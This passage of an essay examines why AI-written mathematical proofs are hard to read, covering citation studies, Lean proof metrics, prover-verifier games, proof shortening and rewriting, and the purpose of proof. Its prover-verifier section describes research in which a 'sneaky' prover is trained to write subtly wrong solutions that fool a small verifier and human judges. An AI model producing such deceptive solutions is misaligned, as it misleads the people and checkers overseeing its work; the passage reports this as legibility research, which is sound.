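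### Did the instructions create the difference?

The models had to end each proof with a list of everything they had used, but Heath was not required to do this. Every proof that joins two points by a line relies on the first postulate, but a human author soon stops mentioning it. Much of the gap could therefore come from how fully the proofs record what they use.

Opus cited about 7.7 sources per proposition and Heath about 4.1, so even if Opus had cited everything Heath did, the overlap for a typical proposition would be only about 0.53 (4.1/7.7). At these lengths, an overlap of 0.37 means that the two share about three sources, so Opus cited roughly three-quarters of Heath's sources plus four or five others.

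The 40% figure has a similar weakness. Opus cited more theorems than Heath did, about 2,150 (60% of 3,575 citations) to his 1,640 (87% of 1,889), so the figure doesn't show that Opus used definitions and postulates in place of theorems. Most of its extra citations were to these foundations, which it cited about 1,400 times to Heath's 250.

The classification of the proofs points the same way. In about two-thirds of its proofs, Opus followed the same line of argument as Heath and differed only in how finely it cited. Fable 5.1 took a different route in only 7% of its proofs, yet it made more than two and a half times as many citations as Heath. A model can evidently follow Euclid closely and still look very unlike him by this measure. (The human check of the classification did not include a sample of the proofs in the "same route" group.)

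Other results are harder to explain as bookkeeping. When the researchers counted only citations of earlier propositions, the models still cited propositions from further back in the book than Heath did. In a separate test, they told GPT-6 Astra to prefer later, more developed propositions, and its citations hardly changed. This second result is weaker evidence, because a preference for later theorems wouldn't stop a model from listing the definitions it had used. A better test would have the same person or program extract the citations from both Heath's text and the models', using one rule.

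Some proofs do differ in substance. Proposition 18 of Book V says that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. Heath's version is a proof by contradiction and cites three earlier propositions. The AI proof cites none of them. It works from Euclid's definition of equal ratios, under which a is to b as c is to d if, for all positive whole numbers m and n, ma is greater than, equal to or less than nb exactly when mc is respectively greater than, equal to or less than nd.

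A proof from this definition can be very short. We need to compare m(a + b) with nb. If n is at most m, then m(a + b) is greater than nb, and m(c + d) is greater than nd. If n is greater than m, we can subtract mb from both sides, which leaves ma to compare with (n − m)b. By assumption, mc compares with (n − m)d in the same way, and adding md back to both sides gives the result for c and d.

This is building from the ground up, and it isn't obviously worse to read. A reader who knows the definition can check it without looking anything up, though those who also know the three propositions may prefer Heath. Li and colleagues expect proofs that cite more distant results to be harder to read, but did not test this on readers.

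Of the three models in the table, Fable 5.1 kept closest to Euclid's arguments but used the most words, while GPT-6 Astra departed from Euclid most often and used the fewest. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but these results show that following a familiar argument doesn't necessarily make a proof short.

### Intermediate claims in Lean proofs

Formal proofs allow more exact measurements because every step is explicit. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) measured proofs from the library of AI-written research mathematics that OpenAI released in 2026. Aryal compiled a random sample of 96 of its 524 projects and compared them with mathlib and two human research projects. The study also included smaller samples from other AI systems, including solutions by Aristotle to the 2025 olympiad and by AxiomProver to the 2025 Putnam.

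Aryal first measured how predictable the text of the Lean files was to a simple language model trained on mathlib. OpenAI's code was much less predictable than mathlib's own, but names accounted for 76% of the gap. Human research code was nearly as unpredictable as OpenAI's. This kind of test mainly detects whether an author follows mathlib's naming conventions, which AlphaProof also did not follow.

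The rest of the study therefore looks at the finished proofs that Lean's kernel checks. One measure concerns intermediate claims, which authors usually state with `have`. Suppose we know that a ≤ b and b ≤ c and want to prove a ≤ c + 1. An author might first state a ≤ c and then use it. Since the author uses this claim only once, proving it at that point instead would make the whole proof slightly smaller. A claim saves space only if the proof uses it repeatedly. If a claim takes five steps to prove and the author uses it twice, writing out its proof both times takes ten steps, while naming the claim takes eight (five for its proof, one for the name and two for the references).

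| Source | Proofs measured | Proofs with an intermediate claim | Proofs larger with their claims than without | Share of available compression realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mathlib | 143,448 | 17% | 13% | 73% |
| Human research projects | 3,195 | 33% | 26% | 61% |
| OpenAI's research library | 25,928 | 47% | 40% | 31% |
| AxiomProver, Putnam 2025 | 353 | 73% | 67% | 30% |
| Aristotle, IMO 2025 | 29 | 69% | 55% | 33% |

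In OpenAI's library, 40% of the proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in the human-written mathlib. Most of this gap exists because OpenAI's proofs are more likely to contain intermediate claims. Among proofs that have at least one, the shares are about 85% for OpenAI and 76% for mathlib.

These claims may be the best part for a reader, since they help make Aristotle's scripts easier to follow than AlphaProof's. By Aryal's measure, 55% of the Aristotle proofs in the sample would be smaller if the claims were removed. Aryal recognises that a claim used once can organise a proof without shortening it, so the 40% measures size and shouldn't be read as a share of badly written proofs.

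Repetition is harder to defend. Aryal replaced every claim with its proof and searched the result for repeated pieces. Proving each piece once and reusing it would shorten the proof. The claims in the original proofs achieve 73% of this possible compression in mathlib and 31% in OpenAI's library (last column of the table).

Automatic tactics account for part of that difference. A tactic such as `omega` writes long, repetitive passages into the finished proof, and authors cannot edit those passages to name the repeated pieces. The gap is smaller in proofs that don't use such tactics, where mathlib achieves 86% of the available compression, human research code 82% and OpenAI's library 55%.

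The possible savings are also small. Aryal's logarithmic averages imply that reuse could shorten a fully written-out proof by about 8% in OpenAI's library and about 3% in mathlib, while the claims already in the proofs save about 2% in both. Missed reuse made only 1.1% of OpenAI's proofs at least twice as long as necessary, so it is probably not why a reader finds one of them exhausting.

### First impressions that failed

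Several differences that Aryal noticed early on shrank or disappeared under closer examination:

- OpenAI's proofs are longer than mathlib's, but mostly because they call more automation.
- They seemed to contain more compression among their own claims. In proofs without automation, there was no significant difference.
- With 67 projects, OpenAI's authors seemed to save more than mathlib's by reusing separate lemmas. With 94 projects, the difference was no longer significant.
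- A model trained on mathlib's finished proofs found the steps in OpenAI's equally predictable. This tie was misleading, because the unneeded claims are very predictable and were hiding the rest. In proofs without such claims, OpenAI's steps were less predictable than mathlib's.

A difference in the mix of steps also remained, along with the extra claims and missed reuse. In their mix of steps, OpenAI's projects were 5.8 times as far from mathlib as random samples of mathlib are from the rest of it. When the output of automation was reduced to single steps, they were still more than three times as far, while human research code was about as close to mathlib as mathlib's own samples. This comparison doesn't control for subject, so OpenAI's choice of mathematics may explain some of the difference.

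Mathlib is a demanding standard because reviewers shorten and rewrite its proofs before accepting them, and contributors write general lemmas for other people to use. The human research projects are a fairer comparison, but there are only two, split into 11 parts for the analysis. The olympiad sample is weaker still. Aryal had to compile everything with one version of mathlib, and 67% of Aristotle's theorems failed because they were written for an older one. Longer proofs are more likely to break this way, so the 29 that remain are probably shorter than average.

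### Understanding

None of these studies tested what people learned from reading a proof. ProofRank came closest, but its four experienced annotators only said which of two proofs seemed simpler or more insightful. They could prefer a proof without being able to explain it to anyone or use its idea on another problem.

Even the annotators' preferences differed. On the rook problem, two of them disagreed about which of a second pair of solutions was harder to follow. GLM-5 matched each interior rook with an empty border square, in careful set notation. GPT-5.4 gave each rook a "defect", the number of attacks by which it falls short of three, and added up the defects over the board. A reader familiar with sets may find the first proof easy, while one used to counting arguments may prefer the second. An average of their ratings doesn't show which proof suits which reader.

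Petrov and colleagues suggest repeating the comparisons separately with school students, undergraduates, teachers, olympiad coaches and research mathematicians. That would show which groups' judgments of simplicity match the AI judge's. Testing whether they understood a proof would take a different experiment, in which they had to use it afterwards.

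## Why training produces these styles, and experiments on making proofs readable

The published proofs show how OpenAI's and Google's models wrote in 2025, but not why. Neither company has released its training data or described the grader it used in training. Explanations of OpenAI's clipped English are therefore based on interviews, the proofs and experiments with smaller models.

### Three explanations of OpenAI's style

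The simplest explanation is that OpenAI didn't prioritize making the model's final answers readable. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview with the project's three core researchers, Alex Wei calls the style "a little atrocious" and says that such a small team "didn't optimize as hard for human readability". He says OpenAI knows how to do this and does it for ChatGPT. The final push for the olympiad took only a couple of months.

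If Wei is right, the solutions should resemble the model's own reasoning, and the usual training for a public product should remove the style. Both seem to be true. Readers noticed that the solutions look like reasoning traces from other models trained by reinforcement learning, and public models in 2025 wrote smooth prose. But the lack of that training only explains why the style remained. A language model first learns from human writing, most of it grammatical, so something later in training must have made this one stop writing in full sentences.

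That push may have been towards shorter drafts. A system that revises its proofs many times saves computation if each draft is brief. Noam Brown says in the interview that the system ran in parallel and had a "multi-agent component", but he gives no details, so it isn't known whether copies of the model exchanged drafts. Pressure to shorten drafts should remove words that carry no mathematics. The missing articles and verbs fit this prediction, but the repeated conclusions, the phrase "So indeed:" and the length of OpenAI's solution to Problem 2 do not. The model could still have picked up its habits from writing short drafts, even if nothing limited the length of the final answer.

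A third possibility is that the grader used in training cared only about content. Wei says that earlier reinforcement learning relied mostly on rewards that a program could verify, and that the new technique made progress on "hard-to-verify tasks". To reward a proof, a grader has to assess the text. If it only looked for a complete and correct argument, good grammar earned nothing, but announcing a claim, giving the reason and labelling the result might have helped the grader find each step. OpenAI's bonza passage has just this mixture of broken sentences and explicit signposts. This explanation fits the text best of the three, but people proposed it after seeing the text, and OpenAI hasn't said what its grader rewarded. (AlphaProof is a clearer case, because its known reward took no account of readers.)

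The explanations are compatible. A grader that ignored grammar could have produced the style, a preference for short drafts could have strengthened it, and nobody then trained it away. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model with graders that differ only in whether they penalise broken sentences. Nobody appears to have published such a test on olympiad proofs.

The curated solutions and general advice that Google gave Gemini could explain its lemmas and numbered steps. But its general training may be enough to explain them, since ordinary models already wrote polished prose without such help.

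### Prover-verifier games

A year before the olympiad result, researchers at OpenAI showed that rewarding only correct answers could make solutions harder to read. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to get the right answers to grade-school word problems, which a program can check. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each question in several ways, and its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. This happened without any pressure to be brief, which weakens the case that such pressure is needed to explain the 2025 style.

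Their remedy was a game in which a large model, the prover, writes solutions and a small one, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. The verifier stood in for a person who can't solve the problem unaided but might be able to check a clear solution.

The prover has two roles. As the "helpful" prover, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. As the "sneaky" prover, it earns them for wrong solutions that do. Each round has three stages:

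1. The researchers train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same problem.
2. They train the prover by reinforcement learning, giving it one of the two roles at random.
3. They add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data and begin the next round with fresh copies of both models.

A wrong solution that fools the verifier in one round becomes a training example in the next, so the sneaky prover has to find a new way to fool the verifier.

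The prover's reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. If V′ is positive, the reward is V′ for a solution that fits the prover's role and −V′ for one that doesn't. If V′ is zero or negative, the reward is −1. A helpful prover therefore gets 0.8 for a correct solution that scores 0.8 above average, and −0.8 for an incorrect one with the same score. It gets −1 even for a correct solution if the verifier rates it less convincing than average.

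Kirchner and colleagues tried a second reward that put correctness first, but it worked less well. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise a style instead of looking for mistakes.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) prints some of the solutions. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. By the third, it gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, but the first multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which is harder to notice than an arithmetic error.

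The helpful solution also changed, growing from two sentences before the game to nine after five rounds. One of the nine announces that the first step is to calculate Aliya's age, which the problem already gives. A hurried reader can check the longer solution easily, though much of it would count as padding under ProofRank's measure of conciseness.

The researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. They dropped four contractors who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements. The contractors made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained hard for correctness as on less optimised ones. They became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's and much more often correct.

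According to OpenAI, training with the game improved accuracy only half as much as training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as 60% with the game and 80% without it, which would put the starting model at about 40%.

The method also depended on the size of the verifier. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable and led to repetitive nonsense, while one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read. The evidence that sneaky solutions became better at fooling people is weak. It comes from a pilot study with ten judges who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their results.

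Judging sums in 45 seconds is also very different from marking an olympiad proof. The training needed problems with known answers, so a solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning would count as correct. Most of the marks for an olympiad solution are for the reasoning, which can't be checked by comparing final answers.

### Separating the solver from the writer

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the tax because their prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. They suggested letting one model solve the problem in any style and training a second to turn the result into a readable solution.

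Kim and Lee tried this with much smaller models. They trained a solver for correctness, froze it, and then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier. On 1,024 test problems, 57.0% of the solver's solutions were correct before translation and 56.9% after. An ordinary prover-verifier game with similar models reached 22.3%. Part of that gap may be because the prover in the ordinary game could not reason privately before writing.

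Separating the two jobs also makes sense because models in ProofRank lost accuracy when they had to be brief while solving a problem. But Kim and Lee did not test their translations on people; they only observed that the solutions generally became shorter and better organised.

A translation only had to give the same final answer as the original to count as "faithful". That is a reasonable check for a word problem, but every attempt to prove that two angles add up to 180° ends with the same statement, so a translation could ruin the argument and still pass.

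### Shortening Lean proofs

Formal proofs don't have this problem, because Lean can check every rewrite. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to shorten Lean proofs. In one version of the training, the reward was the fraction of the proof the model removed, provided Lean still accepted the result. To shorten a new proof, the system generates many candidates, keeps the shortest valid one and starts again from there.

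Gu and colleagues applied this method to Seed-Prover's solutions from the 2025 olympiad. They measured length in tokens, which are roughly the separate names, numbers and symbols in the code. Comments and line breaks didn't count.

| IMO 2025 problem | Tokens before | Tokens after | Reduction | Theorems in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 36,478 | 20,506 | 43.8% | 80 |
| Problem 3 | 16,377 | 7,907 | 51.7% | 52 |
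| Problem 4 | 29,147 | 14,531 | 50.1% | 88 |
| Problem 5 | 8,658 | 4,002 | 53.8% | 14 |

These cuts are large, and each problem took about 3,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor, but the proofs are still long. Seed-Prover's solution to Problem 1 originally had 16 times as many characters as its informal counterpart, so a 44% reduction would leave it about nine times as long. The system also shortened each theorem's proof separately and kept all the statements, so anyone reading the solution to Problem 4 still has to keep track of 88 theorems.

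Before the language model starts, a simple program removes tactics that have no effect on the proof. On miniF2F, a standard collection of competition-style problems, this step alone shortened machine-written proofs by 9% on average. The full method shortened them by 87%, and much of the additional reduction must have come from code that did affect the proof.

One of the examples shows what can be lost. Three numbers satisfy 3a + b + c = −3, a + 3b + c = 9 and a + b + 3c = 19, and the task is to prove that abc = −56. The original Lean proof has 214 tokens and follows the method taught in school. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives b = a + 6, and subtracting it from the third gives c = a + 11. Putting both into the first equation gives a = −4, so b = 2 and c = 7, and the product is −56. The shortened proof has 11 tokens:

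```lean
have : a = -4 := by linarith
subst_vars
nlinarith
```

The short version omits the values of b and c and the two subtractions. Lean's automation can still fill in these steps, but a student who wants to know where −56 comes from has to solve the equations again. An experienced Lean user may prefer the short version because it quickly shows that the problem is routine. For a harder problem, similar cuts would produce something like AlphaProof's two-tactic solution to a problem from the 2020 olympiad, where the interesting step is hidden inside `nlinarith`.

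A reward for brevity also encourages a model to omit intermediate claims that make a proof longer, even though such claims can help a reader.

Gu and colleagues note that their method would work with any measure a computer can calculate, and suggest that combining length with running time might improve readability. They did not ask people to read the proofs before and after shortening, so the study doesn't show whether the shorter proofs were clearer.

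### Following Euclid's steps

Another way to make a formal proof readable is to keep it close to a written proof that people already understand. In *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built Pistis, which translates Euclid's proofs into Lean sentence by sentence. They applied it to 92 propositions from the first three books of the *Elements*.

Euclid proves in Proposition 6 of Book I that if a triangle has two equal angles, the sides opposite them are also equal. For a triangle ABC with equal angles at B and C, he supposes that AB is longer than AC and marks the point D on AB for which DB is as long as AC. The triangles DBC and ACB then have two equal sides with an equal angle between them, so they are congruent. But DBC is only a part of ACB, so they cannot be congruent.

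Mao and colleagues show three valid Lean proofs of this theorem. The first lays the triangle over its own mirror image, which is quick but leaves out Euclid's argument entirely. The second, from an earlier project called LeanEuclid, constructs D but leaves much of the reasoning to a single automatic tactic. The third, produced by Pistis, has a separate formal step for each of Euclid's sentences, in the same order.

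Fourteen researchers and students who knew Lean then compared Pistis with LeanEuclid on 30 propositions. They were independent of the project and didn't know which system had produced which proof. For each proposition, they saw Euclid's text and both formal versions in random order.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average rating for following Euclid's steps | Pistis 4.52, LeanEuclid 3.68 |
| Pistis preferred for representing the textbook | 73.2% of comparisons |
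| Pistis preferred for mathematical transparency | 63.0% |
| Pistis preferred overall | 62.2% |

This blind design avoids the main weakness of the public comparisons in 2025, in which readers knew whose proofs they were judging. Reviewers found Pistis closer to Euclid more often than they preferred it overall, so they evidently wanted more than fidelity to a source. The reviewers were experts in formal methods, so the study doesn't show that someone new to Lean could follow either version.

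Smaller steps also made the proofs faster to check by computer. Lean checked the Pistis proofs for all of Book I in 13.3 minutes. LeanEuclid's took more than seven hours, and seven of its 48 proofs did not finish within the one-hour limit per proof.

Translating every sentence also exposed 52 gaps and mistakes in the source. For example, in the first proposition of Book III, the English edition cites Proposition 9 of Book I for cutting a line in half, but that proposition is about cutting an angle in half. The correct reference is Proposition 10. A system free to prove the theorem in its own way would not need to check this citation.

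The method isn't fully automatic, because a person or another model still has to confirm that each formal step means the same as its sentence. Its geometric language also can't express all of Euclid's propositions. The method needs a good written proof to start from, because it follows that proof line by line. Applied to OpenAI's solution to Problem 2, it would produce a faithful translation of several hundred lines of algebra.

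### Adding examples to a written proof

A proof can also become easier to understand without any change to its wording. In *Explorable Proofs*, Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026) attach a Lean version to a written proof and use it to show each step with specific numbers. One of their examples is the theorem that n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 is always a perfect square. Multiplying the outer pair gives p = n(n + 3), and multiplying the inner pair gives (n + 1)(n + 2) = p + 2, so the whole expression is p(p + 2) + 1 = (p + 1)². If the reader sets n to 1, the page can show that p is 4 and the expression is 4 × 6 + 1 = 25 = 5². Readers can also click on a step to see which earlier steps it uses.

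Sixteen computer science students studied one pair of theorems with this tool and another pair with an ordinary written proof and a chatbot. They had 15 minutes for each pair and then answered questions from memory. This experiment comes closer to measuring understanding than any of the style studies.

An instructor compared the students' descriptions of the proofs without knowing which tool they had used, and preferred those written after using the explorable version in 77.5% of comparisons for one pair of theorems and 90% for the other. On the other comprehension questions, the students averaged 2.59 points out of 3 with the explorable proofs and 1.67 with the chatbot. They were no better at putting scrambled proof steps in order with the explorable proofs than with the chatbot.

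The preferences partly reflect how the students wrote. In one case, the instructor chose a description for its precise notation, although the other gave the same argument in words. The comprehension answers are more convincing. When asked how the theorem could be generalised, one student who had used the explorable version saw that the number added at the end depends on the spacing between the factors. For factors 2 apart, it is 16, as in 1 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 16 = 121 = 11². A student who had used the chatbot thought the number would always be 1.

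The study was small and the theorems were easy. The researchers had to adjust their prompts before the first pair worked, and on one proof the system correctly identified 19 of 22 links between steps. The tool is also designed for theorems about numbers that a reader can choose with a slider. The bonza problem is about a class of functions, so it isn't obvious what the slider would control.

### Rewriting as a finishing step

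Wei and Brown both treat readability as something that OpenAI could have added at the end. Brown told Sequoia Capital that the team could put the olympiad proofs through ChatGPT to make them more readable, and that the proofs remained correct. In the same interview, Brown and Sheryl Hsu admitted that they could not grade the proofs themselves. The three medallists had marked the model's submitted proofs, but there is no mention of anyone marking the rewrites.

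Rewriting a correct proof can introduce errors. *Danus* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for research mathematics in which several AI agents prove small results and another checks each one. Once the main theorem is proved, the system turns these results into a paper. Liu and colleagues found that this "creates new mathematics that was never a fact", because the system compresses steps and joins results that don't quite match. The resulting paper can therefore contain errors even when each result is correct.

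Dropping a single word in a rewrite can make a proof wrong. In the bonza problem, one step proves that any bonza function other than f(n) = n equals 1 at every *odd* prime. Without the word "odd", the function would also equal 1 at 2, and the rest of the argument would then show that it equals 1 everywhere. This would change the answer from 4 to 1. Someone would notice that, but a similar mistake in a step that doesn't affect the answer could easily be missed.

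Danus therefore sends the finished paper back to the checking agent and revises it until the whole text passes. This is sensible, but the checker is also a language model. Liu and colleagues report that the checker almost never accepted a faulty proof, but some of the exceptions skipped steps, a fault that compression is likely to cause.

A rewrite also needs to keep the original proof's faults if readers will use it to assess the original. If the original has a gap and the second model fills it without saying so, the new proof may be better, but it no longer shows whether the original was correct. If the second model instead covers the gap with a confident phrase such as "it follows easily", the proof gets worse even though it looks better.

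Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, rewrite proofs to find such faults. A language model divides a proof into small modules, each with its assumptions, its conclusion and an argument in ordinary language. Because the rewrite can misrepresent the original proof, a model can compare the two and correct any discrepancies. In a separate call, the model then checks each module on its own.

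Their example is a flawed solution to the 2024 problem about aquaesulian functions. Under an early lemma, a certain set cannot contain both d and −d. A later step relies on the stronger claim that all the set's nonzero members have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the lemma but has members of both signs. With the assumptions written out, the checker rejected the later step.

On 200 machine-written solutions to olympiad and Putnam-level problems, the method found about 90% of the incorrect steps when it combined several runs. Asking a model to judge the original proof directly found about as many but raised more false alarms. Because both approaches missed roughly one incorrect step in ten, a rewrite that passes such a check still needs a careful reader if much depends on it. The modules are meant for a machine checker, and people may find the repeated assumptions tedious.

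Rewriting can also help separate style from substance in grading. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to rewrite a proof in precise, formal language without changing the mathematics. If graders then give the two versions different marks, style may have influenced the graders. This only follows if the mathematics is unchanged, so someone has to compare the two versions first.

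How well a finishing step works depends on what is wrong with the proof. A second model can supply missing verbs, typeset formulas and add headings at little risk, provided that someone checks the result. It can also move a lemma to where the reader needs it, but then someone has to check that the proof still follows in the new order. Better sentences alone cannot make a proof explain more. Replacing Gemini's cosine calculation on Problem 2 with the short argument about parallel lines, for example, would require the second model to do mathematics, not just editing.

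OpenAI's team considered posting the ChatGPT versions of its proofs but chose the originals "for full transparency", as Brown put it. The originals were more roughly written, but they were the versions the medallists had marked.

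## Whether a correct but unreadable proof does what a proof is for

Most people who have written about the purpose of proof expect a proof to do more than establish that its theorem is true. If that is all a proof has to do, OpenAI's 2025 olympiad solutions needed no rewriting and AlphaProof's scripts needed no comments.

### What people use proofs for

Michael de Villiers, who studies mathematics education, listed five purposes of proof in *The Role and Function of Proof in Mathematics* (1990). A proof can verify a theorem, explain why it holds, fit it into a system of definitions and other theorems, lead to new results, and communicate mathematics. De Villiers objected to teaching that presents proof only as a way to remove doubt. Mathematicians are often convinced of a statement by examples or intuition long before they can prove it, so they must have other reasons to keep looking for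 a proof.

One proof rarely serves every purpose. In 1989, Gila Hanna, another researcher in mathematics education, distinguished between proofs that prove and proofs that explain. Induction proves the formula for the sum of the first n odd numbers, while the square of dots shows why it holds. In *Proving Is Convincing and Explaining* (1993), the mathematician Reuben Hersh argued that the choice depends on the audience. A research proof has to convince qualified judges, but students are easily convinced and need a proof to explain the result.

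In a 1994 essay that Collas (2026) quotes, the Fields medallist William Thurston wrote, "What we are producing is human understanding." He compared measuring progress by counting theorems to printing out the first 10,000 primes.

In 1979, the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a proof can't earn belief on its own. As *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) summarises their view, confidence in a theorem comes from a social process in which people read the proof, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it. They were criticising efforts to prove software correct by formal methods. They thought those proofs would be too long and dull for anyone to discuss, so they could never earn the same confidence.

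In the same year, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether anyone had really proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed in 1976 that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one arrangement of countries from a long list. For each arrangement, a computer checked that a four-colouring of a smaller map could be adapted to the whole map, so such a map can't exist. People could follow this strategy but could not check all the cases by hand.

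Tymoczko held that a traditional proof is convincing, surveyable and formalisable. The computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem was not surveyable, so mathematicians who accepted it were relying on a computer run much as scientists rely on an experiment. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the result started a long debate about whether a proof that no human can survey is a proof.

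### New proofs of known theorems

Olympiad organisers have proofs of all six problems before the contest starts, so another correct solution, even one checked in Lean, adds almost nothing to anyone's confidence in the theorem. It mainly provides information about the solver.

The correct solutions from AlphaProof, OpenAI and Gemini all serve this purpose, however they read. Readers can't tell from a text who wrote it or with how much help, so the doubts about supervision in 2025 matter more here than the quality of the prose.

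Teaching is a harder test for a machine proof, because students can already read the official solutions and Evan Chen's notes. The proof helps them only if it adds something to these. One way to check is to change the problem slightly and see whether the proof helps solve the new version.

Take the 2020 inequality that AlphaProof proved in two tactics, for numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 that add up to 1. After the first tactic, it remains to show that

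> (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)(a² + b² + c² + d²) < 1.

Would this method still work with 5d in place of 4d? The written proof given earlier contains the answer. One of its steps needs a + 2b + 3c + 4d to be at most a + 3b + 3c + 3d, which is true because d ≤ b. With 5d, the same step would need 2d ≤ b, and the ordering doesn't guarantee that. This suggests trying numbers in which b and d are equal, such as a = 0.97 and b = c = d = 0.01. The left side is then 1.07 × 0.9412, or about 1.007, so the method fails. (The expression in the original problem is only about 0.9 for these numbers, so the theorem itself may survive the change.)

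Someone who had only the Lean script could replace the 4 with a 5 and run it again. They would learn that `nlinarith` had failed, but not whether the inequality was false or the search had missed a proof.

A reader who understands Gemini's lemma about sunny lines can answer, in a few lines, a question the olympiad didn't ask: how many ways are there to cover the triangle of dots with no sunny lines? By the lemma, the numbers of vertical, horizontal and diagonal lines determine where all the lines go. Each covering therefore corresponds to three whole numbers, zero or more, that add up to n. Conversely, any three such numbers give a covering, because the lines remove all n layers of the triangle. There are (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 ways to choose the numbers, which is 15 when n = 4. Gemini's cosine calculation on Problem 2 doesn't help a reader answer new questions in this way.

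OpenAI's solutions offer students less. On Problem 1, the model seems to have followed the usual human route, which is easier to learn from Chen's notes. Its long algebra for Problem 2 would be hard to reuse on other problems. AlphaProof's solution to Problem 2 of 2024 contains an idea worth learning, which is to look at remainders on division by ab + 1. Readers extracted this idea from the code, but one of the official solutions already used it.

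None of the three systems did much to organise mathematics, but olympiad problems rarely require that. AlphaProof's scripts use mathlib but contain no separate lemma that anyone else could use.

### Theorems that nobody had proved before

A proof of an open problem has to establish the theorem as well as explain it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to its model. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

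By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at the frontier. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Readers can check the others only by reading the papers, so poor writing makes verification harder too. The difficulty increases when one result relies on another. A 62-page paper in the release proves that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. It depends on two other new results from the release, which nobody had yet confirmed.

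One of the most important papers concerned the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how far the number of primes below x can differ from the estimate given by a smooth formula. Under the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, all the zeros that matter have real part 1/2, and the error is at most about √x, ignoring slowly growing factors. OpenAI's 199-page paper proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which limits the error to about x^(7/8). For x = 10¹⁶, the limit is about 10¹⁴, compared with 10⁸ under the Riemann hypothesis.

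This result came with a Lean proof, and its formal statement is only nine lines long. Leech and colleagues found a follow-up paper within days, and four other papers in the release cite it. But later papers may use only the theorem, so these citations don't show that anyone had understood the method.

Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, produced with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. According to Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, a four-page brief described the result, but there was no conventional written proof. Alpöge said a written version ran to over 250,000 pages and that it would be inappropriate to post such "slop".

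Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this figure was a joke. Alpöge admitted three days later that he had made the text as long as possible because he found big numbers funny, and that he couldn't have produced anything readable anyway. The real length was 60,000 pages, which would still take more than eight years to read at 20 pages a day. Alpöge also bet that most of the material would prove unnecessary.

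The proof's correctness was clear within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The theorem's statement came from mathlib, and experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the library, two tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. The communities certified only the original hypothesis. Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) notes that four further theorems in the main file extend it to related functions.

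In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". With the four-colour theorem, people at least understood the strategy and left only the cases to a computer.

Alpöge and his collaborators released two other results on the same day, both about equations for fluid flow. A solution "blows up" if some quantity in it becomes infinite in finite time. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked all three results by how well people had "digested" them. The table follows this ranking and adds Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from September, which *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* describes.

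| Result, all in 2026 | What people can read | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | the human proof from the 1990s | over 13 million lines, written in 11 days |
| Blow-up for the Euler equations | a human-readable paper, written with much AI help | yes |
| Blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations | a technically readable paper with a broadly clear strategy, still in need of proper writing | yes |
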